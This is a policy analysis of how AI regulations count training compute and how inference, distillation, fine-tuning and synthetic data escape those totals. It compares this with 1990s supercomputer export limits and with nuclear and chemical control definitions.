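A training threshold set at any level covers only the operations that count as training. Developers can add capability in four ways that add little or nothing to the legal total: having the model reason longer once it is running, distilling another model, fine-tuning a published model that another company trained, and using another model to write synthetic data.

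Europe and California define the total differently. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for general-purpose models require providers, as a general rule, to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. California's SB 53 covers the subject in one sentence. In the text reproduced by the legal website Counsel Stack, the total includes compute for the first run and for any material changes, such as fine-tuning, that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

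### Long reasoning

A language model performs about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token it writes. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer instead of 500, it uses about 20 times as much inference compute. The extra tokens let it try several approaches and check its work. Developers can also have a model answer the same question many times and pick the best or most common answer.

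In early 2025, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere measured the effect of longer reasoning on s1-32B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. When the model was about to finish reasoning, their software removed the stop signal and added the word "Wait", so the model continued. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 50% to 57%. The gain is weak evidence by itself, since the test has 30 questions and the model solved two more. But the researchers did not change the model's parameters, so the training total stayed the same under both laws. At this model's size, a response of 8,000 tokens takes about 5 × 10^14 FLOP.

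The possible savings in training are much larger. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers directly, but only 10^24 if it reasons at length or answers repeatedly. No experiment has measured a trade-off that large. If it were possible and each answer took an extra 10^16 FLOP, the extra compute would equal the training saving after about ten billion answers. A popular chatbot could reach that number within weeks or months, but someone with a few hard problems to solve never would. Long reasoning is therefore a more useful substitute for training to a small group with one goal than to a company with millions of customers.

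### Distillation

In distillation, a "student" model trains on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. The original technique also used the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible next token, but companies that sell access to their models usually withhold these. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains that most distillation today is just training on the teacher's text. The student benefits from solutions that the teacher learned to produce through long and expensive training.

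Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model into several smaller models in January 2025, using about 4 billion tokens. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on AIME and 62.1% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 79.8% and 71.5% for R1. One pass over 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP for a model of that size. Alibaba had used roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the base model, so distillation added about 0.02% to the total. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same base model, the resulting model scored only 47% on AIME.

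These tests cover narrow skills, and the method works less well on very small students, such as one with 1.5 billion parameters that scored 28.9% on AIME. Epoch AI thinks distillation can make training several times as efficient across a broad range of abilities, though it describes the evidence as patchy. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth of ability.

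Both laws count the student's own training. The European guidelines expressly exclude the teacher's training, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1, and SB 53 doesn't mention it.

### Fine-tuning a published model

Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can continue training it from where its developer stopped. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 on 1,000 worked solutions to produce s1-32B took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which is at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Even without "Wait" prompts, this raised the score on AIME from 27% to 50%. A Google model had written the solutions, so the gain came partly from distillation. The extra training used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute Alibaba had used to train the base model.

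Modifying a model can also take more compute than the original training. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, confirmed that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, a published model from the Chinese company Moonshot. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute. For Composer 2.5, built on the same base, Cursor's own share was 85%, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* says Composer 2.5 rivals Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in software engineering at a fraction of the price.

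The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the model's size as 1.04 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active for each token. Moonshot trained the base model on about 30 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP. On that estimate, total training compute was 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP for Composer 2 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP for Composer 2.5. This puts the base model below the European threshold and both of Cursor's models above it. The European total includes the base model's training because the guidelines count the compute used to train any existing parameters that a developer starts from.

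The guidelines use a separate test to decide who is responsible for a modified model. A company becomes its provider, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The European Commission chose a relative limit because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model.

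Cursor's modifications used about three and six times as much compute as the base, far above the one-third limit. But for a base model without systemic risk, the test counts only compute that directly contributes to updating parameters. On a strict reading, that excludes the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning, which is often most of the total. Even then, Composer 2 would fall below the limit only if less than a ninth of Cursor's own compute went into updates.

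The rule was still in place in 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* and the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* both state it unchanged. The FAQ adds that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Smaller modifications can leave nobody clearly responsible for a model above the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes it, and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25, but the second company doesn't become the provider under the one-third test because it added only 22% of the original compute. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) interprets the guidelines as leaving responsibility with the original provider, unless the second company markets the model under its own name or trademark. If the first company had done the extra training itself, it would have had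 to notify the Commission, because the guidelines treat all later work by the same provider as part of one model.

SB 53 is unclear on the same point. Its definition of a frontier model appears to count the original training run, whoever carried it out. But a "frontier developer" is someone who has used or intends to use enough computing power to meet the definition. If a company adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP to a published model trained with 9 × 10^25, the total is above 10^26, but the company's own contribution is far below it. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* argues that the law needs to be clearer about modifications by third parties.

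The question does not arise for a model trained from scratch. In *Composer 2.5*, Cursor says it is training a much larger model this way with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If that means ten times the total for Composer 2.5, the new model would use about 4 × 10^26 FLOP and exceed California's threshold as well.

### Synthetic data from another model

Developers use existing models to write practice problems, rewrite poor web pages and filter out bad text. The helper model doesn't have to be stronger than the one in training, because much of the gain comes from generating many examples and keeping only the best. This compute improves the data instead of adding training steps.

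Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, shows how much compute generating synthetic data can take. According to Epoch AI, it outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Synthetic data was one of several improvements behind that result, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens. The developers used millions of chip-hours to produce the data, according to Interconnects. If the chips averaged 10^14 FLOP/s, each million hours would come to 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a third of the 10^24 or so needed to train the largest Olmo 3 model.

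Under the European guidelines, developers must count the compute used to generate synthetic data only if the public can't access the data. They then count everything the helper model wrote, including samples they discard. The European Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. That justifies exempting a company that finds the data online, but the exemption also covers a company that generated and published the data itself. The Allen Institute publishes its training data, so Olmo 3's European total would leave out most or all of those chip-hours. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data.

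### How developers calculate the total

The European guidelines describe two methods of estimating training compute. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak speed achieved

One method calculates training compute from hardware use. For example, 10,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed perform about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The other method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For most large language models that use all their parameters for every token, this gives the usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens. Every operation counts equally, whatever its bit length, so a developer can't reduce the total by training with 8-bit numbers.

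Providers may use any other method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true total is 1.04 × 10^25. Leaving out a whole category of compute causes a much larger error.

| Compute | European guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counted | Counted |
| Later training by the same developer | Counted | Counted |
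| Another company's training of the base model | Counted | Probably counted for the model, unclear for the developer |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training a distillation teacher | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Running the finished model for users | Not counted | Not mentioned |

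The European exceptions also cover safety tests, failed experiments and the training of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning.

### A distilled model under each law

A hypothetical developer trains a student model with 30 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens of ordinary text, then on 2 trillion tokens from a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters. The teacher generates 8 trillion tokens in total, and the developer discards three-quarters of them. Training the teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

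| Step | FLOP | EU, data kept private | EU, data published | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ordinary text | 7.2 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training on the teacher's text | 3.6 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing the teacher's text | 3.2 × 10^24 | Yes | No | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher | 2 × 10^26 | No | No | Not mentioned |
| Legal total | | 1.08 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^24 |

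The Californian total is based on the assumption that anything the law doesn't mention doesn't count. In Europe, the same model is above the threshold if the developer keeps the teacher's text private and below it if the developer publishes the text. The total for the private case includes the text the developer discarded, and would be 8.4 × 10^24 if that text didn't have to be counted.

A developer who pays another company for access to the teacher may not know the teacher's size. If the teacher had 100 billion active parameters instead of 200 billion, writing the text would take half as much compute, and the private total would fall to 9.2 × 10^24. The developer can estimate the figure, but regulators would have trouble proving the estimate wrong.

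This student would exceed the Californian threshold only if the teacher's training compute were counted. Counting it would have awkward results, however. A small model for phones would be assigned the full total of the frontier model that taught it, and two students of the same teacher would each count the same 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The distillation provision that New York dropped from its bill dealt with such models separately, so it did not need to add the teacher's compute to the student's.

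### How much distillation explains Chinese progress

In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April the White House warned in a memo that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

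In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that names the same three companies as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes distillation as the core of their development strategy and estimates that they extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies reportedly hid their locations behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of the distilled data.

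Some of the advisory's dates are hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's releases. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek had first released both by January 2025, before most of the 12 existed, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. The later models could have contributed to later versions of DeepSeek's models, but not to the original releases that made the company famous.

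In November a US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, according to the Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They called distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model.

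These documents are good evidence that distillation is common, but not that it is the main cause of Chinese progress. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that text from frontier models helps a student model start to reason, but argues that distillation is far from the primary driver. Lambert also doubts that it was crucial. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training. But large-scale reinforcement learning requires a model to learn from its own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace.

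Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter much. At his assumed length of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, they would contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, close to the amount that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into much smaller models. Volume alone therefore doesn't show whether the exchanges mattered. A few billion well-chosen tokens are enough to train a model in a narrow skill, but not to build a frontier model.

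Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold compute disadvantage several times but doesn't close it. A threefold gain would cover about half of a tenfold gap in proportional terms, since another gain of about the same size would close the rest. Distillation would then be very important, but the work of Chinese engineers would still have to explain much of any catch-up. The official's stronger claim remains untested, because nobody has published a comparison of similar Chinese models trained with and without outputs from American models.

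Counting the compute used to generate the text would do little to push this kind of distillation over a training threshold. If Claude had 100 billion active parameters, writing 400 billion tokens would take 8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the European threshold. The text is valuable because of the teacher's training, which the total leaves out. The advisory therefore recommends that companies selling access detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share information about them. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to stop distillation fully this way and that restricting chip sales would have far more effect. American companies could also keep their best models private, but they would lose the revenue from selling access.

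### Regulating inference directly

If capability increasingly comes from inference, regulators could also limit inference compute, but it is hard to choose what to limit. A limit per answer is easy to avoid, because a user can divide a task into many requests or spread it over several accounts. A limit on a model's total use would mostly identify popular products. A chatbot that gives a billion answers a day at 10^14 FLOP each would reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, even if every answer was harmless.

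A limit per customer makes more sense, since cloud companies already record use for billing. Ansari describes how they could check customers' identities and keep records, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Inference is harder to supervise this way than training, because a cloud company handles huge numbers of small requests instead of a few long jobs, and examining them individually intrudes on users' privacy.

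Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that the technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. But none was adequate against a capable state running its own models, and someone who fine-tunes a model can remove its built-in safeguards. The ratings also apply to large commercial providers, whereas a person who downloads a model and runs it on their own chips has no provider to check their identity or keep records.

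Efficiency gains also make an inference threshold less effective over time. Suppose regulators set a limit of 10^16 FLOP per task, and a dangerous task now takes 10^17. If the inference compute needed for the same result falls to a third each year, the task drops below the limit in about two years. Developers can speed this up by training a model on its own best long answers, so that the next version solves the same problems with less reasoning. Some of the inference compute then goes toward generating synthetic data, and the European training total includes that compute if the data stays private.

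The objection is strongest against a limit meant to prevent the use of a particular capability. It matters less if the limit only requires a cloud company to identify its largest customers, because those customers will still be the largest after models become more efficient. But such a rule would not detect a small user with an efficient model, and a small user with a few hard problems benefits most from long reasoning.

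Controls on hardware already cover part of this gap. The November 2026 export rule counts a data centre's capacity whether its customers train models or run them, so a restricted customer can't avoid it by moving work from training to inference. For training thresholds, a better remedy is to test models with the longest reasoning that users can buy. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact. Both measures address what a model can do with extra inference, without requiring regulators to set a limit on inference compute.

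## The computer speed limits of the 1990s

Limits on AI chips have a precedent from 1991 to 2006, when the United States used one speed formula to decide which computers companies could export to countries such as China and Russia without a licence. Ordinary computers kept catching up with the limit, so officials raised it almost a thousandfold in ten years and eventually abandoned the formula. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed many of the increases, and a Stanford University study set out a test for whether any such limit was defensible.

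### Composite Theoretical Performance

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate exports of about ten of the fastest models, identified by name. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see the licensing decisions as arbitrary. As Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart recount in *Building on the Basics* (1995), the two governments replaced the list of names with a speed limit in 1991.

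The new measure, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), was a computer's highest possible speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In outline, an engineer multiplied the number of operations per second by a weight for their bit length:

weight = 1/3 + (bit length ÷ 96)

The formula counted a 64-bit operation as 1, a 32-bit operation as 2/3 and a 16-bit operation as 1/2. It covered both integer and floating-point arithmetic. For a machine with several processors, it added their scores, with an allowance for lost efficiency. It excluded software because officials wanted a figure that exporters could work out from the hardware alone.

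Goodman and his co-authors thought CTP worked about as well as any single number could. But two computers with the same score could differ greatly in usefulness, because the formula gave little or no weight to memory size, the links between processors, and the speed of input and output. TPP, the equivalent measure for AI chips, has the same weakness.

### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

The table combines figures from GAO, the Stanford study and *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a Congressional Research Service report.

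| Date of rule or announcement | Limit (MTOPS) | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer, agreed with Japan in 1991 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | The same civilian buyers (6,500 for military buyers) |
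| February 2000 | 20,000 | The same civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in those countries |

The limit doubled about once a year on average, but industry complained that it rose too slowly. In February 1993 an employee of the workstation maker Silicon Graphics asked President Clinton to lift the 195 MTOPS limit, because the company's desk-side machines now exceeded it.

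The 1996 rule greatly reduced the number of computers that needed approval. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the government issued 395 computer export licences in the 1995 fiscal year and 42 in 1997. The rule also made exporters responsible for deciding whether a buyer was civilian or military, which determined the limit that applied. The difference was often hard to tell in China, where many state companies had military ties. In Russia, a nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 17 American computers illegally, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. The government dropped the distinction between civilian and military buyers in August 2000.

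### The test of two bounds

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned the Stanford study before the 1996 change. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart began with three conditions that any computer export control has to meet: some important military work requires a very fast computer, some hostile country could do that work if it had one, and governments can keep such computers from that country.

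They derived a range for the limit from these conditions. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that governments can no longer control, including any that the restricted countries can build themselves. The upper bound is the speed that important military uses require, counting only uses that need more than the lower bound. A limit below the range burdens exporters without denying anyone a computer, while a limit above it lets military users buy machines that governments could still have withheld.

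Whether governments can control a computer depends on its size, age and price, how many have been sold, whether dealers sell it, and how easily the owner can upgrade it. Silicon Graphics' Challenge servers were hard to control by most of these measures. A customer could buy a small version, well under the speed limit, for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, and later add processor boards without telling the company. The study assumed that such a machine becomes uncontrollable two years after its launch, once a second-hand market has developed.

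For mid-1995, the study put the lower bound at about 4,200 MTOPS. One group of military uses, including acoustic sensor design and radar image processing, began at around 7,000. Another, which included military weather forecasting, began at around 10,000. Any limit between 4,200 and 7,000 was therefore defensible.

The range did not last long. The study expected the lower bound to reach about 7,600 MTOPS in 1997, above what the first group of uses required. Officials would then have to give up controlling those uses and move the limit to just under 10,000. By 2000 the lower bound would exceed 16,000, and they would lose control of most of the second group as well. Some uses would still need far more, such as real-time signal processing for a new kind of towed sonar, which required at least 120,000 MTOPS. But each time the lower bound passes the requirement of another group, the control covers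 fewer uses. Once it has passed them all, no limit can be justified, and raising the limit only reduces paperwork.

Goodman and his co-authors also noted that better algorithms and models gradually reduce the computing power needed for a given problem, and that scientists with poor hardware may have the strongest reason to find such improvements. The two bounds can therefore move towards each other. New problems that need more computing power keep appearing, but an adversary can design a serviceable weapon without solving them. The study concluded that computer controls could no longer stop a country from designing a first-generation nuclear bomb.

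The test has held up better than the numbers the study used in it. GAO objected that the study had no empirical evidence that machines at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. Companies' estimates of how many machines they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand, and the study never calculated what tracking them would cost. It also did not assess what the restricted countries could do with fast computers, because the government had not collected the information. The executive branch raised the limits anyway. Its officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when their own study had concluded that machines twice as fast were uncontrollable.

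### What overtook the limits

Faster ordinary processors undermined the limits most visibly. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market microprocessor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so a single chip exceeded the 1994 supercomputer limit. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Many would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 rule.

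Officials responded by setting the limit just above the next product. They chose 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 because they expected servers with eight processors and a score of 26,000 to be widely available early the next year. The 2002 limit of 190,000 matched a popular server design with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. In the terms of the Stanford test, they followed a forecast of the lower bound and paid little attention to the upper one. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the president's report on the August 2000 increase mentioned 22 military uses of computers up to the new limit. The Stanford researchers' 1998 follow-up study had listed 172, of which 47 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the increase had just released. Those 47 may not all have needed so much speed, because the list recorded the computers people used rather than the slowest that would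 do, but nobody in government had checked. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) made a similar complaint about the 190,000 limit, whose justification concentrated on how easily buyers could get such machines.

Clusters were a more basic problem, because CTP rated computers individually. In 2000 a buyer could link uncontrolled machines to reach about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that people in China and India had the skills to build such clusters. GAO called the whole system ineffective for this reason, and scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

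The Stanford study had been more cautious about clusters. The capacity and delay of a cluster's network were 10 to 100 times worse than those of a supercomputer's internal links. Clusters therefore did well on work that splits into independent pieces, such as image analysis, but badly on problems whose parts constantly exchange data, such as weather prediction. For this reason the study did not use clusters to set the lower bound, although it estimated that about two-thirds of the military research and development projects it examined could make do with clusters or networks of uncontrolled computers. For work that splits easily, a cluster was often cheaper than a supercomputer, so the cost ratio was below 1. Cray Research, which sold supercomputers, argued that the labour of running a cluster would cancel the saving. Los Alamos officials agreed that clusters were harder to operate than to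 build.

Foreign suppliers mattered less than the computer industry claimed. GAO found in 1998 that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market. Their main competitors were in Japan, Germany and Britain, which had similar export controls. Only the German company was known to have sold fast computers to countries such as China and Russia. GAO concluded that those countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

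Foreign computer makers more plausibly weakened the controls. India, frustrated by the conditions attached to an American Cray, introduced its own supercomputer, the Param 8600, in 1992. It had 64 processors and a peak speed of 1.5 billion floating-point operations a second. But its processors, like those in many Chinese and Russian designs, were Western products on general sale. By 1995 uncontrollable Western workstations and servers were faster than most of these machines, so the foreign designs no longer determined the lower bound.

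President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls on fast computers, because no meaningful measure existed. He kept them because a 1997 law required them.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed on a new formula in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought it into American law the following April. The new measure is Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), in weighted teraflops (WT):

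APP = sum over all processors of (W × R)

R is how many trillion floating-point additions and multiplications a processor can perform each second on numbers of 64 bits or more. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for any other processor.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that CTP had come to overrate machines built from ordinary processors. On demanding work, these machines rarely reached their theoretical speed, while vector supercomputers came much closer to theirs. The weights are based on the share of peak speed that each type achieved in practice. CTP had also become hard to calculate, sometimes required confidential design details, and experts could disagree about the result.

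The guide's example of the Cray XT3 shows how the formula works. This supercomputer used ordinary AMD Opteron processors, each performing two operations per cycle at 2.6 billion cycles a second, or 0.0052 trillion operations a second. With 4,096 of them, the calculation is:

0.3 × 0.0052 × 4,096 = 6.39 WT

The Cray XT3's APP was more than eight times the 2006 limit of 0.75 WT. But APP depends on the network as well as the processors. The XT3's Opterons count together because Cray connected them with its own specialized links. If a buyer puts the same processors into four-processor servers connected by Ethernet, only one server counts, and its APP is 0.00624 WT. A cluster of 1,024 such servers has the same peak arithmetic speed as the Cray but about a thousandth of its APP.

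The new formula therefore left clusters uncontrolled and confined the control to machines with specialized parts, which governments could still track. This was a sensible response to a lower bound that had risen above most of the market, but it gave up control over every military use that could run on a cluster. The limit also kept rising under the new formula. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) records one of several increases, and by 2023 the limit had reached 70 WT.

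### Why 64-bit arithmetic missed AI chips

Counting only 64-bit arithmetic made sense for simulations of weather or explosions, in which small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks still work with much less precise numbers, so AI chip designers use most of the silicon for 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. The table compares APP with TPP for four chips, using their makers' published speeds.

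| Chip | 64-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | APP (WT) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 67 | 20 | 15,824 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1 | 0.3 | 2,368 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 1.25 | about 0.4 | 54,000 |
| Google Ironwood | None | 0 | 36,900 |

The H100 has a high APP because Nvidia also designed it for scientific simulation. A server with eight H100s scores about 160 WT, above the 2023 limit. Nvidia left most of the 64-bit circuits out of the newer B300, so its APP is about a fiftieth of the H100's, even though it is more than three times as fast for AI work. A server with eight B300s scores about 3 WT. By the same formula, one 96-core AMD server processor from 2022 scores about 1.1 WT, more than two B300s combined. AMD (2026) still publishes APP figures for such processors.

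Under APP, a large AI cluster whose servers are connected by standard InfiniBand or Ethernet gets the same score as its fastest server, whether it has ten servers or ten thousand.

All four chips would have exceeded the last limit set under CTP, the discarded formula. CTP counted operations on short numbers and gave a 16-bit operation half the weight of a 64-bit one, so the H100 would have scored about 500 million MTOPS, roughly 2,600 times that limit. The United States corrected CTP's bias towards cheap processors by switching to APP, which left out the short-number arithmetic that AI came to depend on. APP was a reasonable measure of scientific supercomputers, but a measure designed for one use may not suit later ones such as AI.

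### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

Several of the pressures that defeated the 1990s limits already affect controls on AI chips. The speed limit is again fixed while products improve every year, and Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card exceeds the highest TPP threshold, much as workstations exceeded 195 MTOPS in 1993. Better algorithms again reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Buyers can again link machines that fall below the limit, and low-communication training weakens the objection that slow networks make such clusters useless.

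At least for training, the cost of substitution differs from that of the 1990s, when the uncontrolled option was often cheaper. A developer who trains on H20s instead of H100s needs several times as many chips. Gaming cards are closer to the 1990s pattern because they offer a lot of arithmetic for their price, but slow links between them limit them much as they limited clusters of workstations.

Concentrated supply gives regulators an advantage today, but the market was also concentrated in the 1990s, when American companies designed nearly all the leading microprocessors. The same chips went into ordinary computers, which companies sold by the million through dealers, so officials couldn't withhold the parts of a supercomputer without restricting office equipment. Most advanced AI chips now go to data centres, so governments can restrict them at the few factories that make them, with much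 less disruption to sales of ordinary computers.

Once a chip leaves the factory, the advantage shrinks. By the Stanford study's criteria, a single AI chip is about as hard to control as a 1990s workstation, because it is small, sells in large numbers and passes through server makers and resellers. A site with thousands of chips is much easier to find. Foreign supply is also a greater threat now, because China has Huawei's Ascend chips, whereas in 1995 it had no competitive processor of its own.

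The other major difference is that the largest AI training runs keep needing larger systems, whereas a 1990s computer that was fast enough to design a particular aircraft stayed fast enough. The upper bound on a limit that follows the frontier therefore rises along with the lower bound. Such a limit can stay defensible for longer than the 1990s limits did, provided officials keep raising it. A limit meant to deny one fixed capability is in the same position as the 1990s limits that protected uses at 7,000 MTOPS.

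Officials applying the Stanford test to AI would also lack the data to set the upper bound for AI chips. In 1995 the researchers could roughly plot the computing needs of about 600 American military projects, but nobody has a comparable list of dangerous AI capabilities and the training compute each one requires.

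## How nuclear, missile, chemical and biological rules define their targets

The computer controls of the 1990s relied on a single number, and officials had few alternatives once ordinary products exceeded it. Nuclear, missile, chemical and biological controls also face substitution, because a determined buyer can often get the same result with another material, machine or method. These controls have used at least six kinds of definition.

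| Form | Example | What triggers the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted quantity | "Effective kilogram" of nuclear material | An amount, adjusted for quality |
| Trade-off clause | Missile Technology Control Regime | The performance a design could reach if its owner adapted it |
| Growing list | Nuclear suppliers' "trigger list" | Equipment made for a listed process |
| Purpose | Chemical Weapons Convention | What the owner intends to do |
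| Function | Screening of DNA orders | What the item does, whatever its name |
| Catch-all | EU dual-use regulation, US supercomputer rule | What the supplier knows about the use |

### The effective kilogram

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, to check that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A limit in plain kilograms would work badly for uranium, because its danger depends on enrichment, the share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, while bombs typically use about 90%. The safeguards glossary of the IAEA therefore defines a weighted unit:

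- for plutonium, the weight in kilograms
- for uranium enriched to 1% or more, the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment
- for uranium between 0.5% and 1%, which includes natural uranium, the weight multiplied by 0.0001
- for more depleted uranium and for thorium, the weight multiplied by 0.00005

By this formula, 25 kg of uranium at 90% comes to 25 × 0.9² = 20.25 effective kilograms. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Effective Kilogram* gives the example of 10 kg at 3%, which comes to 0.009. One effective kilogram equals 1.2 kg of uranium at 90%, 25 kg at 20% or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. A site that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram is a "facility" with full safeguards duties. The country must still give the IAEA information about sites that use less.

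In 1991 Iran imported 1,000 kg of uranium hexafluoride, 400 kg of uranium tetrafluoride and 400 kg of uranium dioxide without reporting them. Together they contained about 1,330 kg of natural uranium, or 0.13 effective kilograms. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) records Iran's argument that it had nothing to report because the total was below one effective kilogram. Iran was wrong, because that threshold only determined whether it had to announce an import in advance. A separate duty to report material of this purity had no minimum.

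That separate duty mattered. Inspectors found 1.9 kg of the hexafluoride missing, and Iranian officials blamed leaking valves. Later in 2003 Iran admitted using it to test centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The missing material came to only about 0.00013 effective kilograms. Because the effective kilogram measures progress towards a bomb's worth of material, an experiment counts for almost nothing, however much the experimenters learn from it.

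TPP is already a weighted quantity, with bit length as the weight. A legal "effective FLOP" would similarly weight each training operation by the efficiency of the developer's methods. Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP and methods two years newer than the legal reference. At the slowest published rate of algorithmic progress, 1.57-fold a year, the run would count as 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. At the fastest, 57-fold a year, it would count as 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 30 times California's threshold.

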